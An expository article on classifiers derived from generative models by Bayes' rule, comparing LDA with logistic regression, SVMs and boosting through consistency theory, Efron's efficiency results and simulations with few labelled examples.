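# Classifiers obtained from generative models by Bayes' rule: consistency, misspecification and comparison with discriminative models

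## How Bayes' rule turns a generative model into a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns one of a fixed set of labels, y, to an input, x. For example, it might label an email "spam", a photograph "dog" or a row of telescope measurements "galaxy". One way to build a classifier is to fit a discriminative model, which gives the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), or only the boundary between the labels. The alternative is to fit a generative model, which describes how inputs are distributed within each class, p(x|y), and how frequent each class is, p(y). Bayes' rule then converts p(x|y) and p(y) into label probabilities, p(y|x). The resulting classifier is implicit, meaning that it follows from the generative model without being trained to classify.

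*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) compares the discriminative and generative approaches to two ways of telling German from Portuguese. A listener can learn a few cues, such as hard consonants and nasal sounds, or learn to speak both languages. Learning to speak both is far more work, but someone who does will notice that Finnish is neither, while a listener who relies on a few cues may confidently call it German. In a generative model, Finnish has a low p(x|y) under both classes; a discriminative model does not estimate p(x|y). A generative model can also produce new examples of a class.

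### The inversion

The joint probability of an input and a label splits in two ways, p(x,y) = p(x|y) p(y) = p(y|x) p(x). Dividing by p(x), and writing p(x) as the sum of the joint probability over all labels y′, gives the inversion formula:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(x|y′) p(y′)

The denominator is the same for every label. To pick a label one therefore needs only the largest product p(x|y) p(y), a point that the course notes MIT's *Discriminative vs Generative Classification* make when they drop the denominator altogether. With two classes, 1 and 0, it is convenient to take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the log-odds:

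log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = log [p(x|1) / p(x|0)] + log [p(1) / p(0)]

If z is the log-odds of class 1, the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the S-shaped sigmoid function. With more than two classes, the same formula applies to any two of them, given that the true class is one of the two, and the log-ratios between classes determine all the probabilities.

Any factor shared by all the class densities therefore cancels in Bayes' rule. If a model of photographs is wrong about the texture of the sky by the same factor for every class, the error does not change its implicit classifier. However, an error that is small relative to an image's total log-density can be large relative to the difference in log-density between two classes, because the total sums contributions from thousands of pixels, many of which have little to do with the class.

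A one-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let two classes be equally frequent, and let x follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each, with mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The normalising constants cancel, the class frequencies contribute log 1 = 0, and what remains is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

At x = 0.5 the log-odds are 1, so the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. Calculating directly from the densities gives the same answer, since they are 0.352 and 0.130 there, and 0.352 is 73% of their sum. The decision changes at x = 0. If the positive class were ten times as frequent as the negative one, the log-odds would rise by log 10 (about 2.3) at every x, and the boundary would move to −1.15.

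At x = 10 the log-odds are 20, so the posterior probability of the positive class is nearly 1, even though the density of that class there is only about 10⁻¹⁸. The generative model shows that such an input is extremely unusual under either class, but applying Bayes' rule discards this information.

### One family of rules, two ways to fit it

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the same construction with many features. It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean vector, μ₁ or μ₀, and a covariance matrix Σ that both classes share. Ting works through the algebra. Each Gaussian contributes a quadratic form in x, and the purely quadratic piece, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, appears once with each sign. Because the classes share Σ, the two pieces cancel, and the log-odds are linear:

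log-odds = wᵀx + b

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = log [p(1)/p(0)] − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

The weight vector w is the difference between the class means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which the classes vary widely. In the one-dimensional example, w = 2 and b = 0. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the boundary would in general be curved.

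Logistic regression assumes directly that the log-odds are a linear function of x and makes no assumption about how x is distributed. It therefore has the same form as LDA but estimates w and b differently. LDA computes the class means, the pooled covariance matrix and the class frequencies, then substitutes them into the formulas above. Logistic regression searches numerically for the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. This problem has no explicit solution, but it is convex, so any local optimum is also global. With ten features, LDA estimates 76 numbers (20 for the means, 55 for the covariance matrix and one for the class frequencies) to obtain the 11 that logistic regression fits directly.

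Naive Bayes, the other generative classifier relevant here, treats features as independent within each class. With 30 yes-or-no features, it needs only 30 probabilities per class, while a full description needs one for each of the 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion per class. If feature j is present with probability a in class 1 and b in class 0, its weight in the log-odds is log [a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))], as derived in the notes from MIT. The weighted features add up, so the rule is again linear and has the form of logistic regression.

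*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) calls two classifiers a generative-discriminative pair when they are obtained by fitting the same parametric family of distributions p(x,y) under different criteria. The generative member is fitted to maximize the joint probability of the inputs and labels. The discriminative member is fitted to maximize the probability of the labels given the inputs, or to minimize the number of training errors. LDA and logistic regression form a pair, as do naive Bayes and logistic regression. Both members of a pair draw on the same family of decision rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of the fitting criterion. Comparing naive Bayes with a large neural network would mix that effect with the effect of the network's far greater flexibility.

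### What counts as a good classifier

The error rate of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Some error is usually unavoidable because classes overlap. For example, if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height will be wrong for at least 40% of people of that height (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label for every input under the true distribution, and its error rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest any rule can reach. In the Gaussian example, this classifier depends only on the sign of x, and the Bayes error is 15.9%.

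Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier without knowing the true distribution, and a given method may be unable to represent it. Hence a more modest benchmark, the best-in-class classifier, which has the lowest error rate among the rules the method can express. For LDA and logistic regression that is the best linear rule. Where the true boundary is curved, the best linear rule can do worse than the Bayes-optimal classifier, however well one chooses the line. (Neither of these is a "Bayesian classifier", which is a learning method: it averages many models, weighted by their posterior probability given the data.)

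Error rates ignore confidence. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true label, takes it into account. A model that gives the positive class a probability of 0.73 has a log loss of 0.31 if the label is positive and 1.31 if it is negative. Suppose somebody models the Gaussian example with the right means but a variance of 4 instead of 1. The log-odds become x/2, and the probability of the positive class at x = 0.5 drops from 0.73 to 0.56. The expected log loss gets worse, but the error rate stays the same because the boundary is still at zero.

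Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit both kinds of model, chooses the parameters under which the training data are most probable. That amounts to minimising the average of minus the log-probability. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, sets out classification and density estimation as separate problems of minimising an expected loss, with the count of errors as the loss in one and minus the log-density in the other. A generative fit belongs to the density problem, and its loss for a single example splits into two parts:

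−log p(x,y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x)

Only the part with p(y|x) matters for predicting the label. A maximum-likelihood discriminative fit minimises that part alone, whereas a generative fit minimises the sum of both parts. If the model cannot fit both parts well, minimising the sum may lead to worse label probabilities but a better fit to the inputs.

KL divergence measures how far a model's distribution q is from the true distribution p. It is the expected value of log p − log q under p, which is the expected extra log loss from using q in place of p, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. For the Gaussian model with variance 4, the divergence is 0.32, even though every decision of the implicit classifier is optimal. This figure includes the log loss on the inputs as well as the labels.

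A model family is correctly specified if it contains the true distribution and misspecified if it does not. In the example above, Gaussians with their variance fixed at 4 are a misspecified family for data with variance 1, but the classification does not suffer. In a generative-discriminative pair, the discriminative model can be correctly specified when the generative one is not. Logistic regression is correctly specified whenever LDA is, but the converse fails because, as Ting points out, Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are sufficient but not necessary for linear log-odds. Yes-or-no features that are independent within each class also give linear log-odds, so logistic regression is correctly specified for them while LDA is not.

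What happens as the training set grows without limit is the subject of consistency, and here the vocabulary is treacherous. von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that the literature has two notions and usually gives both the same name. Under one, a method is consistent if its error rate converges to the best-in-class error. Under the other, the error rate must converge to the Bayes error. They relate the two by splitting the excess over the Bayes error into parts, a split that *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) still uses:

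error rate − Bayes error = (error rate − best-in-class error) + (best-in-class error − Bayes error)

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. The second is the approximation error, which comes from the method's limited set of rules and cannot be reduced by more data. A linear method can therefore be consistent for the best-in-class error while its own error stays far above the Bayes error, however large the sample. Calling a method "inconsistent" is thus not very informative unless the target is specified.

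Even a simple method can fail to reach the Bayes error. von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider inputs spread evenly over an interval, each with a 90% chance of a positive label. The Bayes-optimal rule always predicts "positive" and errs 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example, which is negative one time in ten, so it errs about 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) whatever the sample size. Stone proved in 1977 that a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours converges to the Bayes error for every distribution as the sample grows, provided that k also grows, but more slowly than the sample. Consistency is still a weak requirement. It guarantees nothing about performance on a finite sample, and according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), even learning algorithms that look quite unreasonable can satisfy it.

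### The worry about the indirect route

If only the log-ratio between classes matters, modelling all of p(x|y) seems wasteful. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, states the general principle in his lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, where he dates it to 1995: when solving a problem of interest, "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". His first example applies here, since he advises against estimating a density when one needs a function. He goes further and advises against estimating even a function when one needs only its values at particular points.

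The slides connect the maxim to the curse of dimensionality. If approximating a smooth function of one variable takes N terms, approximating a comparable function of d variables takes N to the power d. Ten terms become ten billion with ten variables, and the data needed to estimate them grow in proportion. Vapnik's remedy is to imitate the outputs of the process that produced the data rather than try to identify the process. This argument is about economy, and it does not establish how much accuracy is lost in a given problem by modelling the process first. Ng and Jordan, though, later described a prevailing consensus that discriminative classifiers are almost always preferable, leaving aside computational matters and missing data.

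In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, towards a chosen class without training a separate classifier. Their method is inspired by an implicit classifier, p(c|z) ∝ p(z|c)/p(z), where c is the class and z is the noisy image. This is Bayes' rule without the class frequencies p(c), which do not depend on the image.

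They caution that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule need not yield a good classifier. They cite Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) for the finding that "discriminative models generally outperform implicit classifiers derived from generative models", even on synthetic data for which the generative model was correctly specified. They also write that when the model is misspecified, as they expect in their own case, "classifiers derived by Bayes' rule can be inconsistent" and all guarantees on performance are lost. For this they cite the 2007 version of Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

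Both claims are stronger than Vapnik's maxim. The claim about correct specification is that the indirect route generally does worse even when the generative model has the right form, so a bad model cannot be the explanation. The passage does not state how much training data the comparison involved, or whether the discriminative model's advantage persists as the data grow. The claim about misspecification concerns unlimited data, but the passage does not specify the target, which is the best-in-class error in Grünwald and Langford's theorem.

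## What theory promises when the generative model is correct

An implicit classifier is close to optimal whenever the generative model behind it is close to the true distribution. To make this precise, let p(x,y) be the true joint distribution and q(x,y) the fitted one. With two classes,

error rate − Bayes error ≤ ∫ |p(x,1) − q(x,1)| dx + ∫ |p(x,0) − q(x,0)| dx

The proof takes a few lines. Fix an input x, let k* be its truly most probable label, and suppose the implicit classifier picks the other label, k. The mistake adds p(x,k*) − p(x,k) to the error rate at that point. Adding and subtracting the model's values splits this cost into three parts:

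p(x,k*) − p(x,k) = [p(x,k*) − q(x,k*)] + [q(x,k*) − q(x,k)] + [q(x,k) − p(x,k)]

The classifier picks k because q(x,k) is at least as large as q(x,k*), so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Each of the other brackets is at most the absolute difference between p and q for that label. Where the classifier picks k*, the excess error is zero. Integrating over x gives the bound. The argument involves only two labels at each x, so it also works for more than two classes, with one integral per class.

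So if the estimated densities converge to the true ones, meaning that these integrals go to zero, the error rate converges to the Bayes error. An implicit classifier from a correctly specified model is therefore consistent in the stronger of the two senses, as long as the fitting method recovers the densities. It is also enough for the KL divergence to go to zero, because the sum of the integrals is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality).

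The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the model uses a variance of 4 instead of 1, the bound is 0.65, which is too weak to be useful, yet every decision is optimal.

Convergence of the parameter estimates does not by itself make the classifier consistent. In one contrived family, θ stands for a uniform density on the interval from −θ to 0, except that θ = 1 stands for the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose one class has θ = 1 and the other has θ = 2. The classes do not overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. If θ is estimated by the largest absolute value seen in each class, the estimate for the first class converges to 1 but almost surely never equals it, so the model puts that class on the wrong side of zero. The resulting classifier mislabels about a quarter of all inputs and labels another half arbitrarily, however large the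 sample. LDA does not have this problem because Gaussian densities change continuously with their means and covariances.

### Why the excess error shrinks like 1/n

The actual excess error usually falls much faster than the bound. With n training examples and a fixed number of parameters, the parameter estimates are typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The estimated densities are then off by a similar amount, so the bound also falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the excess error usually falls in proportion to 1/n.

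The Gaussian example, where the optimal boundary is at x = 0, shows why. If the estimated boundary is at t instead, only the inputs between 0 and t change label, and their number grows in proportion to t. The two labels are almost equally probable there, so mislabelling one of these inputs adds only a small amount to the expected error, and that amount also grows in proportion to t. Multiplying the two gives an excess error proportional to t², here about 0.121t². A boundary at 0.1 raises the error rate from 15.87% to 15.99%, and a boundary at 0.2 raises it to 16.35%, four times as large an increase. Since t is typically of order 1/√n, the excess error is typically of order 1/n.

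For LDA, the variance of t in this example is about 2/n. Half of it comes from estimating the two class means and half from estimating the class frequencies. With 1,000 examples, the boundary is typically off by about 0.045, and the average excess error is 0.024 percentage points. The variance for logistic regression also shrinks as 1/n, but with a slightly larger constant.

### Efron's comparison of LDA with logistic regression

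Efron (1975), in *The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis*, calculated those constants for two Gaussian classes with different means and a shared covariance matrix. LDA and logistic regression are both correctly specified in this setting, so both converge to the Bayes error. He compares them by asymptotic relative efficiency, the large-sample limit of the ratio of LDA's expected excess error to that of logistic regression. An efficiency of one half means that logistic regression needs twice as much data as LDA to reach the same excess error.

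A change of coordinates turns the shared covariance matrix into the identity and puts the class means at +D/2 and −D/2 on the first axis, without changing any error rate. D is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance between the means in units of the spread within a class. The one-dimensional example has D = 2. With equally frequent classes, the Bayes error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D/2.

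In d dimensions, an estimated boundary can be shifted along the first axis or tilted towards any of the others. For equally frequent classes, Lee (2010), in *Comparison of the Efficiency of Classification Methods*, gives the expected excess error of a linear method as approximately

φ(D/2) / (4Dn) × (V₀ + V₂ + … + V_d)

where φ is the standard normal density, V₀ is n times the variance of the estimated intercept, and V_j is n times the variance of the estimated weight on feature j. V₁ is missing because an error in the weight on the first feature rescales the log-odds without moving the boundary, at least to this order of approximation.

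For LDA, each of the d terms in the bracket equals 4(1 + D²/4). For logistic regression, each equals 4/A, where

A = exp(−D²/8) E[sech(DZ/2)]

Z is a standard normal variable, E is the expected value, and sech(u) is 2/(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ). A has a simple meaning. In logistic regression, an example at x carries information about the intercept in proportion to p(1|x) p(0|x), and the average of this product over all inputs is A/4. Dividing LDA's variance by that of logistic regression gives Efron's result for equally frequent classes:

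efficiency of logistic regression = (1 + D²/4) exp(−D²/8) E[sech(DZ/2)]

When the classes overlap heavily, logistic regression is almost as efficient as LDA. At D = 1, where the Bayes error is 31%, its efficiency relative to LDA is 0.995. This falls to 0.90 at D = 2, where the Bayes error is 15.9%, and to 0.64 at D = 3, where the Bayes error is 6.7%. At D = 3, logistic regression therefore needs about 1.56 times as much data as LDA. Efron wrote that logistic regression is typically "between one half and two thirds as effective" for statistically interesting values of the parameters. With equally frequent classes, that range corresponds to Bayes errors of roughly 4% to 7%.

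The number of features cancels out of the formula. Ruizvelasco (1991), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic-Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant-Analysis*, later found that the efficiency for testing hypotheses about the coefficients equals the one Efron obtained from error rates and does not depend on the number of features.

When class frequencies are unequal, the efficiency of logistic regression, measured by error rate, does depend on the number of features. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, restate Efron's general theorem, which gives this efficiency as a weighted combination of a one-feature case and a many-feature case. If 90% of examples belong to one class and D = 3, the efficiency is 0.67 with one feature and approaches 0.51 as the number of features in the formula grows. Pang, Du and Zhu observe that imbalance generally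 lowers the efficiency, although mild imbalance can raise it slightly when there is only one feature.

### Where LDA's advantage comes from

Unlike logistic regression, LDA also fits p(x), and when the model is correct, the distribution of the inputs contains information about the boundary. Under the Gaussian model, the inputs form a mixture of two clusters, and the means and covariance matrix that determine w and b also determine the clusters' positions and shape. At D = 4, the two clusters are clearly visible without labels. Someone who knew that each class was Gaussian could locate the boundary quite well from the unlabelled inputs and would need labels mainly to match the clusters to the classes.

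The Fisher information in the joint distribution, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, is the sum of contributions from log p(y|x) and log p(x). Maximum likelihood on the joint distribution uses both and, in large samples, attains the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. The same argument applies to any regular, correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters, Gaussian or not, so adding correct information about p(x) cannot increase the large-sample variance of the boundary. If discriminative models outperform correctly specified generative ones, as Ho and Salimans reported from earlier work, the explanation must lie outside these large-sample conditions.

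The meaning of A explains why LDA's advantage grows with separation. An example far from the boundary has p(1|x) close to 0 or 1, so the product p(1|x) p(0|x) is close to 0 and the example gives logistic regression almost no information about the intercept. The average product is 0.25 if the classes coincide, 0.11 at D = 2, 0.05 at D = 3 and 0.017 at D = 4. LDA estimates each class mean by averaging all the examples in the class, so an example far from the boundary counts as much as one close to it.

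Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, extends the calculation to other distributions of the exponential family, which includes the gamma, Poisson and Weibull distributions. With class frequencies treated as known, the variance of the estimated log-odds at a point x is approximately a sum of one term per class:

[T(x) − mean of T in the class]² / (number of examples in the class × variance of T in the class)

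T is the sufficient statistic, the function of the data that carries all the information about the parameter. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, T is x itself, and the formula gives 2/n for each class at the boundary, or 4/n for both. Estimating the class frequencies adds another 4/n, which brings the total to 8/n. The log-odds have slope 2, so dividing this total by 2² recovers the boundary's variance of 2/n.

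### Support vector machines and boosting

Logistic regression is an intermediate case, since it still models the label probabilities. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, extended Efron's analysis to methods that fit a boundary without modelling probabilities. They described each method as choosing the linear function f(x) that minimises an average loss. The loss depends on the margin s, which is f(x) for a positive example and −f(x) for a negative one, so a negative margin is a mistake.

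The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is 1 − s for margins s below 1 and zero above. The smooth SVM squares the hinge loss. Boosting normally combines many simple rules into one classifier, but Lee and Wang allowed it only linear functions and treated it as minimising the exponential loss, e⁻ˢ. For equally frequent classes, these three methods had the following efficiencies relative to LDA, shown with Efron's figures for logistic regression.

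| D | Bayes error | Logistic regression | SVM | Boosting | Smooth SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 0.872 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| 1.5 | 22.7% | 0.968 | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.981 |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.736 | 0.925 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.786 | 0.664 | 0.537 | 0.820 |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 | 0.343 | 0.678 |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.486 | 0.411 | 0.190 | 0.521 |
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 0.371 |

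At D = 3, the SVM needs about 1.8 times as much data as LDA, and boosting needs 2.9 times as much. Boosting's efficiency relative to LDA is (1 + D²/4)/exp(D²/4), which falls quickly as the classes move further apart. It falls because the exponential loss puts so much weight on outliers. An example with a margin of −3 has an exponential loss of 20, compared with a hinge loss of 4 and a logistic loss of about 3. When the classes are well separated, a few such examples can have a large effect on the fitted boundary.

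The smooth SVM does better than logistic regression at every separation in the table, even though it models no probabilities. Lee and Wang attribute this to the smooth SVM's resemblance to least squares. Ordinary linear regression on labels coded +1 and −1 gives weights proportional to LDA's, and for equally frequent Gaussian classes it is as efficient as LDA in the limit. So a method can match LDA's efficiency without specifying a density, if its loss uses the data in the way the Gaussian model would. Nothing suggests that squared loss would match the correct generative model for other distributions.

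With unequal class frequencies, the SVM and its smooth variants get the boundary's direction right but its position slightly wrong. Their excess error does not go to zero, so their efficiency relative to LDA is zero in the limit. At D = 2, with up to 92% of examples in one class, the excess that remains is nevertheless only around a tenth of a percentage point. The errors of logistic regression and boosting still converge to the Bayes error when class frequencies are unequal.

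Lee and Wang also checked the theory on finite samples. They simulated Gaussian data with five features, at D = 2 and D = 3, for training sets of 50 to 1,000 examples, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The average excess error was nearly linear in 1/n. LDA had the smallest slope, followed by the smooth SVM, logistic regression, the SVM and boosting, as the theory predicts. So with few features, the asymptotic ranking is informative even at moderate sample sizes.

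### How much accuracy is at stake

Relative efficiency compares excess errors that may both be tiny. In *Expected Error Rates for Logistic Regression Versus Normal Discriminant Analysis*, McLachlan and Byth (1979) compared the error rates themselves in Efron's setting. They found that logistic regression is not much worse than LDA even when the classes are widely separated, and remarked that this was not obvious from earlier work on relative efficiency.

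The formulas above show the size of the gap. Inserting LDA's variances gives an expected excess error of about d φ(D/2)(1 + D²/4)/(Dn), and dividing by the efficiency gives the figure for logistic regression. The expected error rates with ten features, 1,000 training examples and equally frequent classes are:

| D | Bayes error | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 16.11% | 16.13% |
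| 3 | 6.68% | 6.82% | 6.90% |
| 4 | 2.28% | 2.34% | 2.47% |

At D = 4 logistic regression needs almost three times as much data as LDA, yet using it raises the error rate by only about 0.13 percentage points. Wide separation between the classes makes logistic regression inefficient, but it also leaves few inputs near the boundary to misclassify. The gap in error grows in proportion to d/n, so it matters more when labelled examples are scarce or expensive.

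Lakkapragada's experiments are consistent with this. He drew 1,000 single-feature training examples from gamma, exponential and Poisson classes and fitted both the correct generative model and logistic regression. The log-odds are linear in x for all three, so logistic regression was also correctly specified. Both methods had the same average accuracy over 100 trials: 67.9% on the gamma data, 69.2% on the exponential and 82.2% on the Poisson. For one feature and 1,000 examples, Efron's theory gives differences of a few thousandths of a percentage point. Differences that small would not be detectable here, because accuracy varied by about one percentage point from trial to trial.

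A fourth case, with Weibull classes, shows that a correct generative model can also supply the right transformation of the feature. The log-odds are linear in x³, so logistic regression on x is misspecified, while logistic regression on x³ would be correctly specified. Both the generative model and logistic regression on x still reached 87.2% accuracy, since each only has to place one threshold on a line, but their probabilities differed much more. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 1.7 percentage points for the generative model and 4.1 for logistic regression.

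### The conditions behind the result

Efron's result assumes a fixed number of features and a sample that grows without limit, so it does not rank the two classifiers when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. With d features, LDA's covariance matrix alone has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 5,050 for 100 features, so a large sample can still be small relative to the number of parameters. Logistic regression also has a problem with small samples. If a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, the likelihood has no maximum, because ever larger weights keep improving the fit. This is more likely when the classes are well separated, which is also when Efron's formula gives LDA its greatest advantage.

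Guarantees for finite samples exist, but they are looser. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* (2025) notes that, by standard arguments, LDA's error rate is with high probability at most the Bayes error plus a term of order √(d/n). With ten features and 1,000 examples, √(d/n) is 0.1, whereas the d/n of Efron's analysis is 0.01. The paper also studies a model that is larger than necessary, in which each class is fitted with a mixture of two Gaussians with unequal weights although it is really a single Gaussian. The model is fitted by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating which component produced each example and refitting the components. After a number of EM steps of order log(n/d), the resulting classifier has the same √(d/n) guarantee. A correctly specified family can therefore be somewhat too large without losing this guarantee, although the extra component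 could still increase the error above the Bayes error by a constant factor, which a bound of this kind would not show.

The advantage over logistic regression also requires the Gaussian model to be exactly right. LDA gains precision by using the distribution of the inputs as evidence about the boundary. If the classes are not Gaussian, that evidence can be misleading, and LDA can converge to the wrong boundary. Logistic regression's error still converges to the Bayes error as long as the true log-odds are linear in the inputs, whatever their distribution.

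## A simulation in which the correct generative model loses

Ho and Salimans' claim about correctly specified models rests on 2004 simulations in Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, which studies how to learn when only some training examples have labels. Labelling often takes an expert's time, while unlabelled inputs are easy to collect. Generative models were the usual choice, and the simulations tested whether a discriminative method could compete with them.

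### Fifty features and few labels

The two classes were Gaussians in 50 dimensions, with independent features of variance 1. One had mean *a* in every feature and the other had mean −*a*, with *a* chosen to give a Bayes error of 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The training sets contained 50, 100 or 200 labelled examples and 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 times as many unlabelled ones. For each of the 75 settings, Grandvalet and Bengio drew ten training sets and measured errors on 10,000 test examples.

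The generative model was the one behind LDA, so it was correctly specified. A labelled example contributes p(x,y) to the likelihood, and an unlabelled one contributes p(x), the sum of p(x,y) over both labels. Because of that sum, the parameters that maximise the likelihood have no explicit formula, so Grandvalet and Bengio used expectation-maximisation (EM). Each round of EM applies Bayes' rule with the current parameters to compute each unlabelled example's class probabilities. It then recomputes the means, covariance and class frequencies, counting an example that is 70% likely to be positive as 0.7 of a positive example and 0.3 of a negative one. Labelled examples count fully towards their own class.

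An iteration of EM never lowers the likelihood, but EM can get stuck at a poor local maximum. To rule this out, Grandvalet and Bengio started EM at the true parameters, an advantage unavailable in practice.

Logistic regression cannot learn from an unlabelled input, because it assigns probabilities only to labels. Grandvalet and Bengio fitted it once on the labelled examples alone and once with an entropy penalty, which brings in the unlabelled ones. The second version maximises

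Σ_labelled log p(y|x) − λ Σ_unlabelled H(x)

H(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|x)

H is the entropy of the predicted label, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0.69 when the two classes are equally probable, 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. The penalty therefore pushes the boundary away from the unlabelled examples and into regions where inputs are rare, which helps if the classes form separate clusters. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

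Both versions also had weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Grandvalet and Bengio tuned λ and the weight decay by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest. The mixture model had no penalty to tune.

The average error rates over all 75 settings were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, labelled and unlabelled data | 15.6% |
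| Logistic regression, labelled data only | 14.9% |
| Logistic regression with entropy penalty | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression with every label revealed | 10.4% |
| Bayes error | 7.7% |

Although the mixture had the right model, more data and a privileged starting point, it did worse than a method that ignored the unlabelled examples. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points, and each of the two averages had a margin of ±0.3.

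The ranking also reverses as the number of unlabelled examples grows, which the average does not show. At a Bayes error of 5%, the mixture did poorly with three times as many unlabelled as labelled examples, while the entropy penalty already improved logistic regression considerably. With 100 times as many, the mixture was the most accurate of the methods trained on the partly labelled data. Because the average weights every setting equally, the ranking it gives depends on how many small training sets the grid contains.

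Unlabelled examples helped most when the Bayes error was low. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the best accuracy any method can achieve. When the clusters are well separated, learning without any labels is almost as accurate as learning with some. A generative model can therefore gain a great deal from unlabelled data if it has enough to locate the clusters.

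### The cost of the covariance matrix

The mixture has 1,376 parameters: 100 for the two means, 1,275 for the covariance matrix and one for the class frequencies. Logistic regression has 51. The smallest training sets had only 100 examples, labelled and unlabelled together. Grandvalet and Bengio point out that both models can represent the optimal rule, so the difference in error must come from estimation. They attribute the mixture's poor results on small samples to its parameter count, which grows with the square of the number of features.

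Errors in the estimated covariance matrix harm the classifier more than the matrix's share of the parameters suggests, because the classifier uses its inverse. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as features. The estimated variances then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, depending on the direction. The inverse gives the direction with the smallest estimated variance a weight of about 12, although the correct weight is 1 in every direction.

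Bodnar, Mazur and colleagues (2017), in *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions*, study LDA when the number of features d is comparable to the number of examples n. With c = d/n below 1 and equally many labelled examples from each class, LDA's error rate is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

(D/2) × D/√(D² + 4c) × √(1 − c)

D is again the distance between the class means in units of the spread within a class. Without the last two factors, the formula would give the Bayes error. The factor D/√(D² + 4c) reflects the loss of accuracy from estimating the means, and √(1 − c) the loss from estimating the covariance matrix. If the covariance is known, the last factor disappears.

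The next table applies the formula to 50 features and a Bayes error of 5%. The calculation uses the sample sizes from the simulations with 50 labelled examples but assumes that every example is labelled, which is more favourable than the conditions under which the mixture was fitted.

| Total examples | Covariance estimated | Covariance known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| 200 | 8.6% | 5.8% |
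| 550 | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| 1,550 | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 5,050 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

With 100 examples, estimating the means raises the error by 1.5 percentage points, and estimating the covariance adds almost 8 more. With 5,050 examples, both increases are negligible, which is consistent with the mixture's success with 100 times as many unlabelled examples.

The simulations are therefore compatible with Efron's large-sample result, which favours LDA when its model is correct. For 100 examples, his calculation predicts an LDA error of 10.8%, compared with 14.3% in the table. For 5,050 examples, his calculation agrees with the simulation.

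### Only one side had a penalty

Logistic regression needed weight decay because a linear boundary can separate any 50 points in 50 dimensions, except in degenerate arrangements, so with 50 labelled examples the unpenalised likelihood has no maximum. Very strong weight decay makes the weights small and, for equally frequent classes, proportional to the difference between the class means. LDA gives the same rule when it is constrained to treat the features as independent with equal variances, as they were here. Tuning could therefore move logistic regression towards the case in the table's last column, while the mixture had to estimate all 1,275 distinct entries of the covariance matrix.

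A fairer contest would also regularise the generative model. Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, include such a comparison among their simulations. One of their methods is shrinkage LDA, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix by an amount calculated from the data. With 200 labelled examples, independent features of equal variance and a Bayes error of about 6.7%, the error rates were:

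| Features | Plain LDA | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Shrinkage LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 16.6% | 12.3% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| 200 | 43.5% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| 500 | 31.0% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 15.5% |
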